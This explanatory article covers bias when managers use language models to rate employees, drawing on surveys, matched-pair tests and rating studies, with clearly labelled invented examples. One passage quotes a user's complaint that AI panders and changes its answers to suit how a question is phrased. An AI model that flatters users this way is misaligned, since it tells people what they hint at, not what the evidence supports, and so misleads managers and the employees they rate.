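# Perceived bias when AI helps evaluate people, and whether telling it to be neutral works

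## How AI is used to evaluate people, and how bias is measured

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that produce text in response to text. Many managers now use them to help assess the people who report to them, and some find the results biased even after asking the model to be neutral. Suppose a manager pastes half a page of notes on an employee, Dana, into a chatbot and asks for a neutral scorecard, with a rating from 1 to 5 and a written comment on each of several criteria. Her notes mention that Dana argued against two deadlines and turned out to be right about one. The scorecard gives Dana a 3 for teamwork and describes her as abrasive under pressure. This looks slanted to the manager, who suspects that a man with the same record would have received a better assessment.

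She may be right, but the 3 could also come from a model that gives almost everybody a 3, or from a phrase in her own notes that she no longer notices. She can't tell which by rereading the scorecard, and each explanation has a different remedy.

### What managers hand over

Dana's manager asked for both a piece of writing and a judgement. Some employers separate the two. At JPMorgan Chase, managers may use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations but not to assign performance scores or make promotion decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025). UNC Charlotte's *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* (2026), a US university's guidance for supervisors, has a similar rule. Writing and judgement are hard to separate in practice, since a drafted paragraph that calls someone's year "solid" is already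 close to a rating. Drafting seems to be the main use. Dellarocas argues in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (2026) that most companies use the technology only to produce polished versions of the traditional written review more quickly.

Other companies do ask AI for the rating. *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* (Sweeney, 2026) describes Tailor Brands, a business-services platform where managers used to read a portion of the dozens of customer-support records created each week. An AI system now scores every record daily, and managers typically look at each employee's highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Tiffany Keller Hansbrough, a professor of leadership at Binghamton University, told Sweeney that AI should not write comments on performance because it "didn't see the performance". Her objection applies more strongly to Dana's case than to Tailor Brands, because a support record contains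 the exchange with the customer, while the chatbot has only the manager's account of Dana.

A model can behave differently when it ranks people against each other, for a promotion or a layoff, than when it evaluates them individually. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a disparity that appeared when models chose between job candidates but was not apparent when they evaluated résumés one at a time. AI is also used to help set pay. The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026) covers a Syndio tool that recommends salary offers for job candidates, drawing on internal pay policies, market rates and company targets. Vendors of such tools have an interest in presenting them as fair and explainable. Managers also ask general-purpose chatbots about raises, although these were not designed for that purpose.

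### How common it is

The highest figures come from Resume Builder, a company that runs a résumé-writing site. Its report, *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, covers 1,342 US managers whom the polling platform Pollfish surveyed in June 2025. Of these managers, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those, or about 61% of the full sample, used it for decisions about their direct reports. Within that 61%, nine in ten used AI to assess performance, 78% to determine raises, 77% promotions and 66% layoffs. About a fifth said they let AI make decisions without human input often or all the time. Axios, in *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025), pointed out that the data do not show whether managers used AI to organise material for a review or asked it to make the decision.

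A Gallup survey gives another reason to discount these numbers. Gallup surveyed 22,368 employed US adults in late 2025, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* reports that 55% of managers used AI in their work, including those who used it only a few times a year. If that is right, 61% of managers cannot have been using it to make decisions about staff some months earlier. Resume Builder accepted only respondents with at least an associate degree and a household income of $75,000, which probably tilted its sample towards AI users. Use has grown since Gallup's survey. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that half of US employees surveyed by Gallup in February 2026 said they used AI in their role, up from 46% a quarter before.

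A third of managers is a more believable figure for written reviews. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, published in October 2026, cites a Headway survey in which 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found that 41% had drafted or revised reviews with AI, but the two surveys worded the question differently, so the drop may mean little. HubSpot, a software company, gives a similar figure, 35%, in its *AI Performance Review Playbook*, but it doesn't state the sample size and includes other staff as well as managers.

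Much of the use of AI to evaluate employees happens outside any official system. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, which sells AI training, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of HR departments used AI. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, and talent management was among the least common. (SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Managers evidently use AI on their own instead, and Carrier Management (2025) notes that many are making up their own rules. The Predictive Index surveyed 399 managers in July 2026, and HRD's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?* reports that 44% had entered employees' names or performance details into public AI tools. Only 45% of organisations had a written policy on AI in performance management, according to CIO Dive's account of the same survey. The Predictive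 Index sells an HR platform that competes with the free chatbots it warns about.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers and found tools for evaluating workers at 90% of US firms, 35% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. These tools include any software that sets targets or keeps a performance leaderboard, whether or not it contains AI. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase. In Resume Builder's survey, 71% of respondents who managed people with AI were confident that it could decide fairly. None of these surveys measured whether the assessments were actually biased.

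### How a model arrives at an assessment

A language model writes a small piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, normally with some randomness. Those probabilities depend on the model's training, the prompt, and the material the user supplies. In training, the developer adjusts the model to predict enormous amounts of human writing and then tunes it towards answers that people prefer. In Dana's case, the model learned from training what reviews usually sound like and which descriptions tend to accompany which kinds of people. Nearly all its information about Dana herself comes from the notes.

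AI systems can pick up bias from a company's past reviews or from what managers enter. Lauren Hicks, an employment lawyer, warned in a Bloomberg Government article that if past reviews contain gendered language or harsher scores for one race, an AI system can absorb the pattern and repeat it more consistently than a person would. In the same article, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, doubted that these tools can tell fair criticism from unfair criticism in what managers enter.

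A neutrality instruction is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to be neutral, fair or unbiased, or to ignore traits such as gender. Like the notes, it is text that the model's probabilities depend on, so it may well shift them. But the model has no separate bias-producing component for the sentence to switch off, and Dana's name and her manager's adjectives are still in the text. No one can work out the size of the shift by reading the prompt. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on AI scoring in medicine, cites earlier findings that AI ratings are sensitive to details as slight as the order of the scoring criteria or the labels on the scores. A sentence about fairness could move ratings too, and not necessarily in the intended direction.

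### What a user may be calling bias

Dana's manager suspects a demographic gap, which is a difference in average rating or selection rate between groups when the material about them is the same. Of the accusations discussed below, this is the most serious and the hardest to check from one scorecard.

Two other rating errors affect employees regardless of group. Leniency is a tendency to give too many high ratings and too few low ones, and centrality is a tendency to give too many ratings near the middle of the scale. The economists Rilke and Sliwka note that researchers have documented both in human supervisors for decades. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* explains that managers are lenient because they don't want to justify a poor rating to an unhappy employee whose cooperation they need. A chatbot has no such relationship to protect,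 but language models show the same two patterns when the information about performance is vague, according to IZA's *AI as the Evaluator*. An excellent employee who gets a 3 because of centrality may still take it personally. Centrality can also hide a demographic gap, because if all ratings are 3 or 4, they can't differ much between groups, even when the written comments do.

Two more terms, from research on AI essay marking, are useful for scorecards. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses "severity" to mean a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference, and "halo" to mean sub-scores that move together more than real ability would explain. If Dana's 3 for teamwork lowered her rating for technical skill, that would be an example of halo.

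An order effect is a change in the model's choice caused only by who comes first in the list. Researchers have documented it in models that compare pieces of text, and it matters whenever a manager asks a model which of two people to promote. It cannot explain Dana's scorecard, because she was the only person in the prompt.

Finally, the slant may come from the notes. Suppose the manager wrote "difficult" about Dana where she would have written "firm" about a man. A model that summarises the notes faithfully will carry that word, or its connotation, into the scorecard. The manager then correctly sees bias in the scorecard but blames the model instead of her own notes.

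### The matched-pair test

To isolate a demographic gap, researchers give the model the same material twice and change only a sign of group membership, such as the name. They borrowed this matched-pair test from studies of human employers. Where the model makes a yes-or-no choice, the result is a subtraction:

**gap = selection rate for group A − selection rate for group B**

For ratings, the gap is the difference between the groups' average scores rather than their selection rates. If the gap is zero, the averages are equal. Otherwise, its sign shows which group scored higher.

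In a hypothetical example, a researcher collects notes on 200 employees and makes two versions of each employee's notes, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's. She submits all 400 versions separately to an AI and asks each time whether to recommend the person for promotion.

| Invented results for 200 pairs | Man's version recommended | Man's version not recommended |
|---|---|---|
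| **Woman's version recommended** | 62 | 30 |
| **Woman's version not recommended** | 18 | 90 |

The model recommended 92 of the 200 women's versions (46%) and 80 of the men's (40%), a gap of 6 percentage points in favour of women. The table also shows that the answer changed in 48 pairs, 30 times in the woman's favour and 18 times in the man's, so most of the changes cancelled out in the overall gap. Some of them may have nothing to do with names, because a model picks words partly at random and can give two different answers to an identical prompt. If names made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would still turn up about one time in nine. A careful researcher would want more pairs before calling the gap real, and would also submit identical versions twice to learn how often the answer changes by itself. Dana's manager could try swapping the name in her own prompt, but she would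 learn almost nothing from a single pair.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a test of this kind on 11 models, in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. Women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than White men, often by a few percentage points, which is the opposite of what Dana's manager suspects. But the test covered hiring, where the model reads an applicant's own words, so the result may not carry over to a review based on a boss's opinion.

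The test can also miss unfairness in the notes, because both versions contain it. If the notes are unfair to Dana, the gap can still be zero.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

A model that passes the matched-pair test is neutral in that it treats identical records the same way. People also use "neutral" to mean that a model selects real members of each group at the same rate. US employment lawyers look for differences in these rates, which they call disparate impact, and the lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed advised companies to audit their AI systems for it.

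Outcome audits examine real people rather than matched pairs. Stanford University (2026) reported on a study of hiring tools in which 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where the tool appeared to be biased. Some of the criteria looked neutral, such as scores from a game that applicants played, but a tool can apply the same scoring rule to everyone and still select groups at different rates.

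The two meanings can conflict, as another invented example shows. A company has 100 men and 100 women up for promotion. Forty of the men and 25 of the women have led a major project, and the model recommends exactly those people. Swapping names changes nothing, so the matched-pair gap is zero, but the gap between the men's and women's recommendation rates is 15 percentage points. To close that gap without changing the criterion, the model would have to recommend some women who haven't led a major project or pass over some men who have. Identical records would then get different recommendations depending on the name, which the matched-pair test would detect.

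The company could change the criterion instead. David Walton, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, told Bloomberg Government that employers should adjust or drop a feature or weighting that may cause a disparate impact. Whether that makes the process fairer depends on facts outside the prompt, such as whether the new job requires experience of leading projects and whether men got first choice of those projects. The underlying question is whether to treat individuals alike regardless of group, which the Manhattan Institute calls long-standing and polarising. Telling a model only to "be neutral" does not settle that question, so two managers could look at the same 15-point gap and disagree about whether the model had followed the instruction.

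## Why people perceive AI assessments as biased or fair

Dana's manager became suspicious after reading a single scorecard, and most people who call an AI assessment biased or fair have little more evidence than that. Researchers don't know how often managers ask for a neutral assessment and find the result slanted. The surveys discussed below cover whether employees or the general public would trust AI to evaluate people, and none covers managers' experience of this. Researchers know more about what makes an assessment feel fair, and much of it has nothing to do with accuracy.

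### First-hand accounts

Anthropic, which develops Claude, used the model to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about AI for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values, 27% raised unreliability, 11% worried that AI was too agreeable, and 5% mentioned bias and discrimination. The 5% does not measure how many people had met a biased answer, since the question was about what could go wrong. The write-up also gives no example of someone who used AI to assess another person.

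In an earlier round, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals and published the transcripts, so researchers could search them for managers who had used AI to rate their staff. Anthropic quotes a chemical engineer who complained that AI panders to users and "changes its answer depending on how they phrase a question". This bears on Dana's case because, if the engineer is right, a manager who hints that she expects bias may get a different scorecard simply because she hinted, and the new one may be no more accurate.

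*An AI Performance Review with Significant Impact* gives a more direct account, although it is one employee's unverified story. The employee had written a summary of the year's work for a new manager, who also had feedback from colleagues. The resulting review put the employee in the bottom 3% of the company and cost them their bonus and any pay rise. One sentence in the review called the employee "The Author", so the employee concluded that the manager had pasted the summary into Gemini, Google's chatbot, and not corrected the wording. HR replied that company policy allowed managers to use AI to help with reviews.

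The employee then gave Gemini the same documents and prompts, got a far more balanced review, and concluded that the manager had edited the AI's draft to make it worse. One rerun can't establish that, though it may be true. The manager may have typed in extra instructions, or Gemini may have changed in the meantime. The employee also reran the review only because the first one was so bad, and a second attempt after an unusually bad result tends to look better even if nothing else has changed. Dana's manager blames the model for her scorecard and this employee ended up blaming the human manager, but neither had enough evidence to be sure.

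Some users expect an AI's assessment to be slanted and still find it useful. In *a biased LLM as a bias check in hiring*, an interviewer describes a candidate who made a bad impression in a one-to-one conversation, perhaps through nerves. The interviewer would have rejected the candidate on gut feeling, but also consulted a language model and treated its view like another person's, as "tilted, imperfect, and useful". This makes sense if the model's slant differs from the interviewer's, but if both have the same prejudice, the model's agreement will only make the interviewer more confident.

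### Trust in AI depends on trust in the boss

Employees often say that software could treat them more fairly than their manager does. People Matters' *Who's more biased in compensation decisions* reports two surveys by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. In October 2024, 87% of nearly 3,500 employees said that algorithms could give fairer feedback than their managers. In an earlier survey of over 3,300 employees, 57% said that humans were more biased than AI in pay decisions. Emily Rose McRae, an analyst at Gartner, called the trend "a damning indictment of how employees feel about managers". The 87% agreed only that algorithms could be fairer, and some of them may still doubt that the one at their own company is.

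People are less keen when asked whether employers should use AI in this way. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, conducted in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. In the survey, 39% opposed using AI to evaluate how well people do their jobs, 31% were in favour and 29% were unsure. Opposition was stronger where more was at stake. Respondents opposed using AI analysis to decide promotions by 47% to 22%, and opposed using it to decide whom to fire by 55% to 14%.

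Yet 47% of the same respondents thought AI would be better than humans at treating all job applicants alike, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Among people who saw racial bias in performance evaluations as a problem, more expected AI to reduce it than to increase it, though Black adults were more likely than others to expect an increase. Someone can consistently believe that AI would treat everyone alike and still not want to be judged by it. Respondents also tended to think AI would be worse than humans at spotting potential in an applicant who didn't quite fit the job description. Opinion may well have changed since 2022.

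Yunshil Cha, an accounting researcher, tested how much people's views of AI evaluation depend on the human alternative. *UNH research finds employees perceive computers as more trustworthy* (University of New Hampshire, 2025) describes her experiment, in which 120 participants imagined working at a company where either an AI or a human supervisor would evaluate them. Some read that the supervisor had previously recommended them for promotion over their teammates, while others read that the supervisor had recommended the teammates.

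| What participants expected of the supervisor | Trust in the AI's evaluation (out of 7) | Trust in the supervisor's evaluation (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against them | 4.66 | 2.71 |
| Bias in their favour | 4.43 | 5.08 |

Trust in the AI differed by only about a quarter of a point between the two situations, while trust in the supervisor differed by more than two points. Participants seem to have been judging the supervisor, using the AI as a roughly fixed point of comparison. Those who stood to gain from the supervisor's bias trusted the supervisor more than the AI, so bias alone didn't make people distrust the supervisor. However, Cha's participants were reacting to a description of an AI, and a badly worded scorecard might have changed their minds.

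In a study co-authored by Sauciuc and described by Reworked, employees from underrepresented minorities worked harder after a negative evaluation if their employer used AI for evaluations than if it used human managers, and white men did the opposite. One possible reason is that people who expect prejudice from a boss find criticism easier to take seriously when it comes from software.

### Lower pay that still felt fair

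Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, used a real task rather than imagined scenarios. Each of 382 players of Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things, had three ten-minute rounds in which to make an iron pickaxe. The players first rated their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. After each round, a manager gave them one of the same three ratings, worth nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents, and the players said how fair the evaluation was.

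The researchers randomly assigned the players to four kinds of management. The first group had human managers who had performed very well in a training phase. The second had an AI system that applied human-defined rules about how quickly a player should progress towards the pickaxe. The third had a different AI system, a decision tree trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. In the fourth, human managers made the decision after seeing the rule-based system's recommendation. Neither AI system was a language model, so the experiment shows how people react to ratings from an AI, but not how chatbots rate people.

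| Source of the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' own ratings | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents (implied) |

The rule-based system paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet workers found its evaluations just as fair on average. The margin of error allows for a small drop in perceived fairness, but not one as large as the decision tree caused. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional response. Workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether human managers rated them above or below their own self-rating, but much less so when the rule-based system did the rating. People may take less offence at a low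 rating from something that cannot intend disrespect. Workers became sensitive to the gap again when a human delivered ratings based partly on the same system's advice.

Another possible reason is that many workers got exactly the rating they expected, since the rule-based system overwhelmingly gave middle ratings and 61% of workers had put themselves in the middle category. It also gave half as many "beginner" ratings as the human managers did. It saved money by almost never rating anyone as advanced, but workers who expected and received 20 cents had no way of knowing that a human manager might have paid them 50.

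Workers' perceived fairness and motivation did fall when the decision tree rated almost half of performances as "beginner" and cut pay by about 60%. The participants were mostly young men who couldn't talk to each other, and the experiment lasted about 40 minutes. Employees who can compare their ratings over a year might be more likely to notice that they are underpaid. Even so, the result suggests that managers could be wrong to take silence as a sign of fairness, because a model could underrate a whole team without anyone on it feeling wronged.

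### An award decided by chance

People can also see unfairness for reasons that have little to do with how an evaluator decided. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put 556 US adults into teams of three and asked each team to pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects. They told participants that a manager would give the best player an extra £0.50. They also said whether the manager was a human or an AI, and whether the manager was male, female or of unspecified gender. There was actually no manager, and the winner was random.

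Winners and losers went through the same lottery, but winners generally rated their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than they had expected, while losers generally lowered their ratings. Ratings fell most for AI managers presented as female.

Cui and Yasseri also estimated these differences statistically, comparing each group with people who had won under a male human manager and adjusting for participants' earlier opinions. Women who lost under a "female" AI rated its fairness about 3.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Under a "male" AI the difference was about 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. But women who lost under an AI of unspecified gender rated it just as low as those who lost under a female one, so prejudice against female managers can't be the whole explanation. Among men, the differences were about 2.9 points for a female AI and 2.0 for an unspecified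 one.

Losers also judged the manager more harshly the more they thought they had contributed. For each point by which a losing woman rated her own contribution above her teammates', she rated a human manager's fairness about 0.75 points lower and an AI's about 0.44 points lower. The smaller effect for AI fits the muted reaction in the Minecraft experiment. A 12-minute puzzle with a £0.50 prize is very different from an annual review, and stronger feelings about a real review could make these effects larger or hide them. Still, Dana's view of her 3 would probably depend partly on what she thought she deserved and on whether she thought the chatbot or her manager had chosen it.

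### Explanations and effort

Making an AI system more accurate won't necessarily make it seem fairer. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies on AI performance evaluation published between 2019 and 2025. The systems were more consistent and better at prediction, but employees did not automatically trust them more. How the employer ran the system mattered more, including whether the ratings were explained and whether employees had a say in introducing it. Employees viewed systems that used job-related data more favourably, and often worried about discrimination when systems used demographic data.

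Nine studies is a small base, and Jebaratnam's summary gives no effect sizes. Still, her point about explanations raises a problem for anyone who pastes notes into a chatbot. Dana's manager can't explain where the 3 came from. If she asked the chatbot, it would write a plausible justification that might not describe how it arrived at the rating.

AI evaluation can also change the work people produce. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people in the US to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. They measured behaviour and did not ask about fairness.

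People who wrote captions for ChatGPT to judge wrote longer ones than those writing for a human, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on each. They pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10% in the other group, which suggests that they more often had outside help. At equal length, both ChatGPT and human graders gave the ChatGPT group's captions lower marks. Without the adjustment for length, the human graders slightly preferred that group's captions, so whether they were worse depends on how much credit length deserves. One possible reason for any drop in quality is that praise from a machine means less. Participants with a human judge rated their happiness at a high score 4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.09 for those with ChatGPT.

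If a manager announces that AI will assess everyone's self-review, employees may therefore write their reviews differently, and that alone could shift the ratings. This is a guess based on image captions, but a plausible one.

Almog and colleagues also found a grading fault that a user could mistake for bias. When they asked ChatGPT to grade a caption on all three criteria at once (interesting, effortful and accurate), it sometimes gave identical grades with the same justification, which looks like a halo effect. They solved the problem by using a separate prompt for each criterion. A manager who sees a row of identical 3s could try this before concluding that the model is biased against Dana.

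### How a neutrality prompt changes perception

The clearest evidence that telling AI to be neutral can change people's perceptions of bias comes from answers about politics, not assessments of people. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents made 180,126 evaluations in total, comparing models' answers head to head.

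On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. The same pattern appeared in a later round that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, where Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models. How biased a text seems therefore depends partly, but not entirely, on who is reading it, since people with opposing politics often agreed on the direction of the slant.

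The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. Respondents found the new answers less slanted and of higher quality, and Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell particularly among Republicans. The neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". A Google model's neutral answer on whether to abolish the death penalty included strong arguments on both sides and a statement that there was no consensus.

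Giving both sides is reasonable for a question about values, but an employee's record is partly a matter of fact. If Dana met every deadline, a comment that she "shows both strengths and room for growth in meeting deadlines" sounds balanced but is wrong. Hall makes a similar point about politics, telling Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea". In his own essay, he recalls that in February 2024 Gemini gave no definite answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more.

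So a neutrality instruction can probably make the comments on a scorecard sound fairer, although this experiment did not test that. Respondents judged the wording of political answers, not ratings of individuals. A chatbot could change "abrasive under pressure" to "direct, with room to grow as a collaborator" and still give Dana a 3. Her manager would then be more satisfied with a scorecard that was no better for Dana. Asking the chatbot whether its scorecard is biased would not show whether it is, since Hall and his colleagues found that models' judgements of political slant often differ from people's.

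### What one scorecard can show

Dana's manager can immediately check whether her own notes support the comment. If nothing in them describes Dana's manner, the model added "abrasive", and the manager can delete it whatever the cause. If the criticism is already in the notes, the problem started with her. A lawyer at Ogletree Deakins told Bloomberg Government that when the input to an evaluation is flawed, every later employment decision "inherits that bias". The manager can't tell from the scorecard whether the model would have called a man abrasive too.

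The rating is even less informative. Suppose that an unbiased model would give these notes a 3 in 60% of attempts and a 4 in the other 40%, while a model biased against women would give a 3 in 75% of attempts. These numbers are invented. If the manager started out thinking that the two kinds of model were equally likely, then after seeing a 3 she should put the probability of bias at:

**0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 56%**

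That is barely more than the 50% she started with. A 3 would be strong evidence only if an unbiased model would rarely produce one.

She could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the model gives Dana a 4 and a warm comment, but would have given a man with the same notes a 5. Neither Dana nor her manager has any reason to complain, so nobody investigates. This also happens in hiring. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, a researcher at Oxford, told Fortune (2021) that someone rejected by a biased algorithm "certainly won't know", whereas a face-to-face interviewer might reveal their prejudice.

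Several results from similar software don't necessarily amount to independent opinions. In an audit of hiring tools reported by Stanford University, researchers found that the algorithms were much more likely to act identically than companies deciding independently would be, and that an applicant could be "universally rejected" as a result. To the applicant, that would look like several employers independently reaching the same verdict. Similarly, if Dana's manager asks the same chatbot again and gets another 3, she has not obtained a second opinion.

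Changing the name is a better idea, but doing it only once can easily mislead her. Suppose she replaces Dana with David and changes the pronouns. Even the unbiased model in the example would give David a 4 in 40% of attempts. Because she already has a 3 for Dana, a 4 would make the model seem to favour a man. The employee who reran the review through Gemini had the same problem.

A more reliable version takes perhaps an hour:

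1. Decide beforehand what to compare, such as the teamwork rating and whether the comment criticises the person's manner.
2. Make two copies of the original prompt that differ only in the name and pronouns, and look for other signs of gender in the notes, such as membership of a women's network.
3. Start a new conversation for every attempt and turn off any memory feature, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
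4. Run each version at least ten times, and leave out the scorecard that raised the suspicion in the first place.

Suppose Dana gets a 3 in six of her ten runs and David in three of his, and all the other ratings are 4s. Dana's average is 3.4 and David's is 3.7. Even if the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up more than one time in three, so what looks like bias could easily be chance. With 50 runs of each version and the same proportions, such a gap would turn up by chance less than one time in a hundred, and the manager could reasonably conclude that changing the name and pronouns had affected the rating.

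That conclusion would apply only to these notes and these two names. To find out whether the model generally rates women lower, she would need a matched-pair test on many employees' notes. She could also check whether her own wording lowered the ratings by removing every adjective from her notes, leaving only what Dana did. If the ratings then rise for both Dana and David, her wording probably contributed to the original 3. Testing a scorecard that seemed fair would also be worthwhile, since she would otherwise miss any gap there.

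## Ratings on a five-point scale: CEOs, job applicants and online workers

Swapping Dana's name for David's can expose a model that treats the two differently, but not one that gives almost everybody a 3. Detecting that requires looking at many ratings together, preferably of people whose performance is already known. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) did this in three studies in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*. They had GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, rate chief executives, job applications and online workers. The model returned only a number, and the studies differed in how much information it received.

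### Chief executives

For each CEO, the prompt gave the model only the person's name, the name of their S&P 500 company, and a scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding") like the ones many employers use. It included no results or goals, so the model had to rely on whatever it had learned in training about that person's performance in 2024. Rilke and Sliwka then repeated the exercise with a percentile scale, on which a 5 meant the best 20% of S&P 500 CEOs and a 1 meant the worst 20%.

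| Share of people at each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rating CEOs, ordinary scale | 0.0% | 0.4% | 60.6% | 36.8% | 2.2% |
| Human bosses rating managers at a multinational's US offices | 0.0% | 1.5% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| AI rating CEOs, percentile scale | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.3% | 33.6% | 13.5% |
| Correct answer on the percentile scale | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

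The human ratings come from an older study of 2,540 managers, which Rilke and Sliwka include for comparison. Of the ten human distributions they plot, this one is closest to the AI's. At one firm, by contrast, 81% of employees got a 3, and at another, half got a 4 and almost a third got a 5. But in all ten, as in the AI's ratings, almost no one got either of the two lowest ratings.

On the ordinary scale, no one can prove that the model was wrong, because 60% of CEOs may really have met expectations. The percentile scale can reveal an error, because a fifth of any group is by definition in its bottom fifth. The model put only one CEO (0.2%) there, when it should have put about 100. The instruction mostly raised the ratings, moving the average from 3.41 to 3.57, further from the correct average of 3.

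A rater who knows little about someone will make smaller errors on average by guessing near the middle, so centrality, meaning a shortage of both 1s and 5s, would be reasonable. But a lack of knowledge can't explain why the model was also lenient, placing 47% of CEOs above the middle category and less than 4% below it.

Psychologists have found that people differentiate more when they rate several employees together, so Rilke and Sliwka also had the model rate CEOs in groups of three or five. The ratings spread out, but even in groups of five on the percentile scale, only 0.8% of CEOs (about four people) landed in the bottom category, and the average went up again.

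### Job applications

In the second study, Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to write short application texts for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five quality levels from the bottom fifth to the top fifth. The quality of each text was known only as the level the model had been asked to write at. For example, a bottom-fifth applicant for a business analyst job "used Excel a bit", while a top-fifth applicant had improved forecast accuracy by up to 15%. A separate session of the same model then rated the texts without being told the intended quality.

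When the model rated applications one at a time on the ordinary scale, its main error was rating weak ones too high. Applications from the bottom fifth mostly got a 2 or a 3, and those from the next fifth clustered around 3 and 4. Its ratings of strong applications were more accurate. A hiring manager using these ratings would have had trouble telling a poor application from an average one.

Rating five applications together on the percentile scale nearly solved the distribution problem, with about 20% of applications in each category. IZA, the economics research network that published the paper, says in its summary that the model still tended to avoid placing applications in the bottom 20%, which seems inconsistent with this result. The two remedies had different effects on whether the right applications got the low ratings.

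| How the model rated | Rating of a middle-quality application | Average distance from the intended quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale, one at a time | 3.71 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary scale, five together | 3.45 | 0.51 |
| Percentile scale, one at a time | 3.68 | 0.68 |
| Percentile scale, five together | 3.19 | 0.53 |

These figures follow from the regressions that Rilke and Sliwka report. Rating five people together cut the error by roughly a quarter to a third, while groups of three brought little or no gain in accuracy. Adding percentiles to groups of five moved the average rating closer to the middle but made the ratings no more accurate. So when a chatbot gives a manager well-spread scores, the spread isn't evidence that the model has identified the weaker employees.

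This may not carry over to performance reviews. The same model wrote and rated the applications, and the bad ones are close to caricature, while real employees differ in subtler ways. The groups of five also came from the full range of quality, but the five people who report to Dana's manager might all be good. If the manager asked for one person at each rating, the weakest member of a strong team would get a 1. It would be safer to define the percentiles against everyone in the same job at the company and to describe typical performance. It would also help to shuffle the names and run the prompt again, since the order of the names could affect the ratings when people are rated together.

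### Online workers

In the third study, each person's rating could be checked against their true performance. The data came from an earlier experiment, *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, in which Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) paid 780 people on Amazon's crowdwork site to type out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker saw ten pages of ten images, with a time limit of 17 to 25 seconds per page. True performance was the percentage of the 100 images a worker got right, which averaged 42.5%.

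Other participants played the supervisors. In one part of the experiment, each supervisor saw the worker's result on one randomly chosen page, along with the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's percentage over all ten pages. Some supervisors knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus, at two cents per point. The researchers paid the bonus, so a generous rating cost the supervisors nothing.

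Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information about 260 of these workers. They then fitted a straight line through each set of ratings to show how the rating rose with the worker's score on the page:

**AI rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page score**

**Human rating = 18.3 + 0.573 × page score (+ 9.7 if the rating set a bonus)**

A worker who got three of the ten images right, a page score of 30%, would get a rating of about 36 from the AI. A human would rate the same worker at about 35 without a bonus and 45 with one. The bonus made no detectable difference to the AI's ratings.

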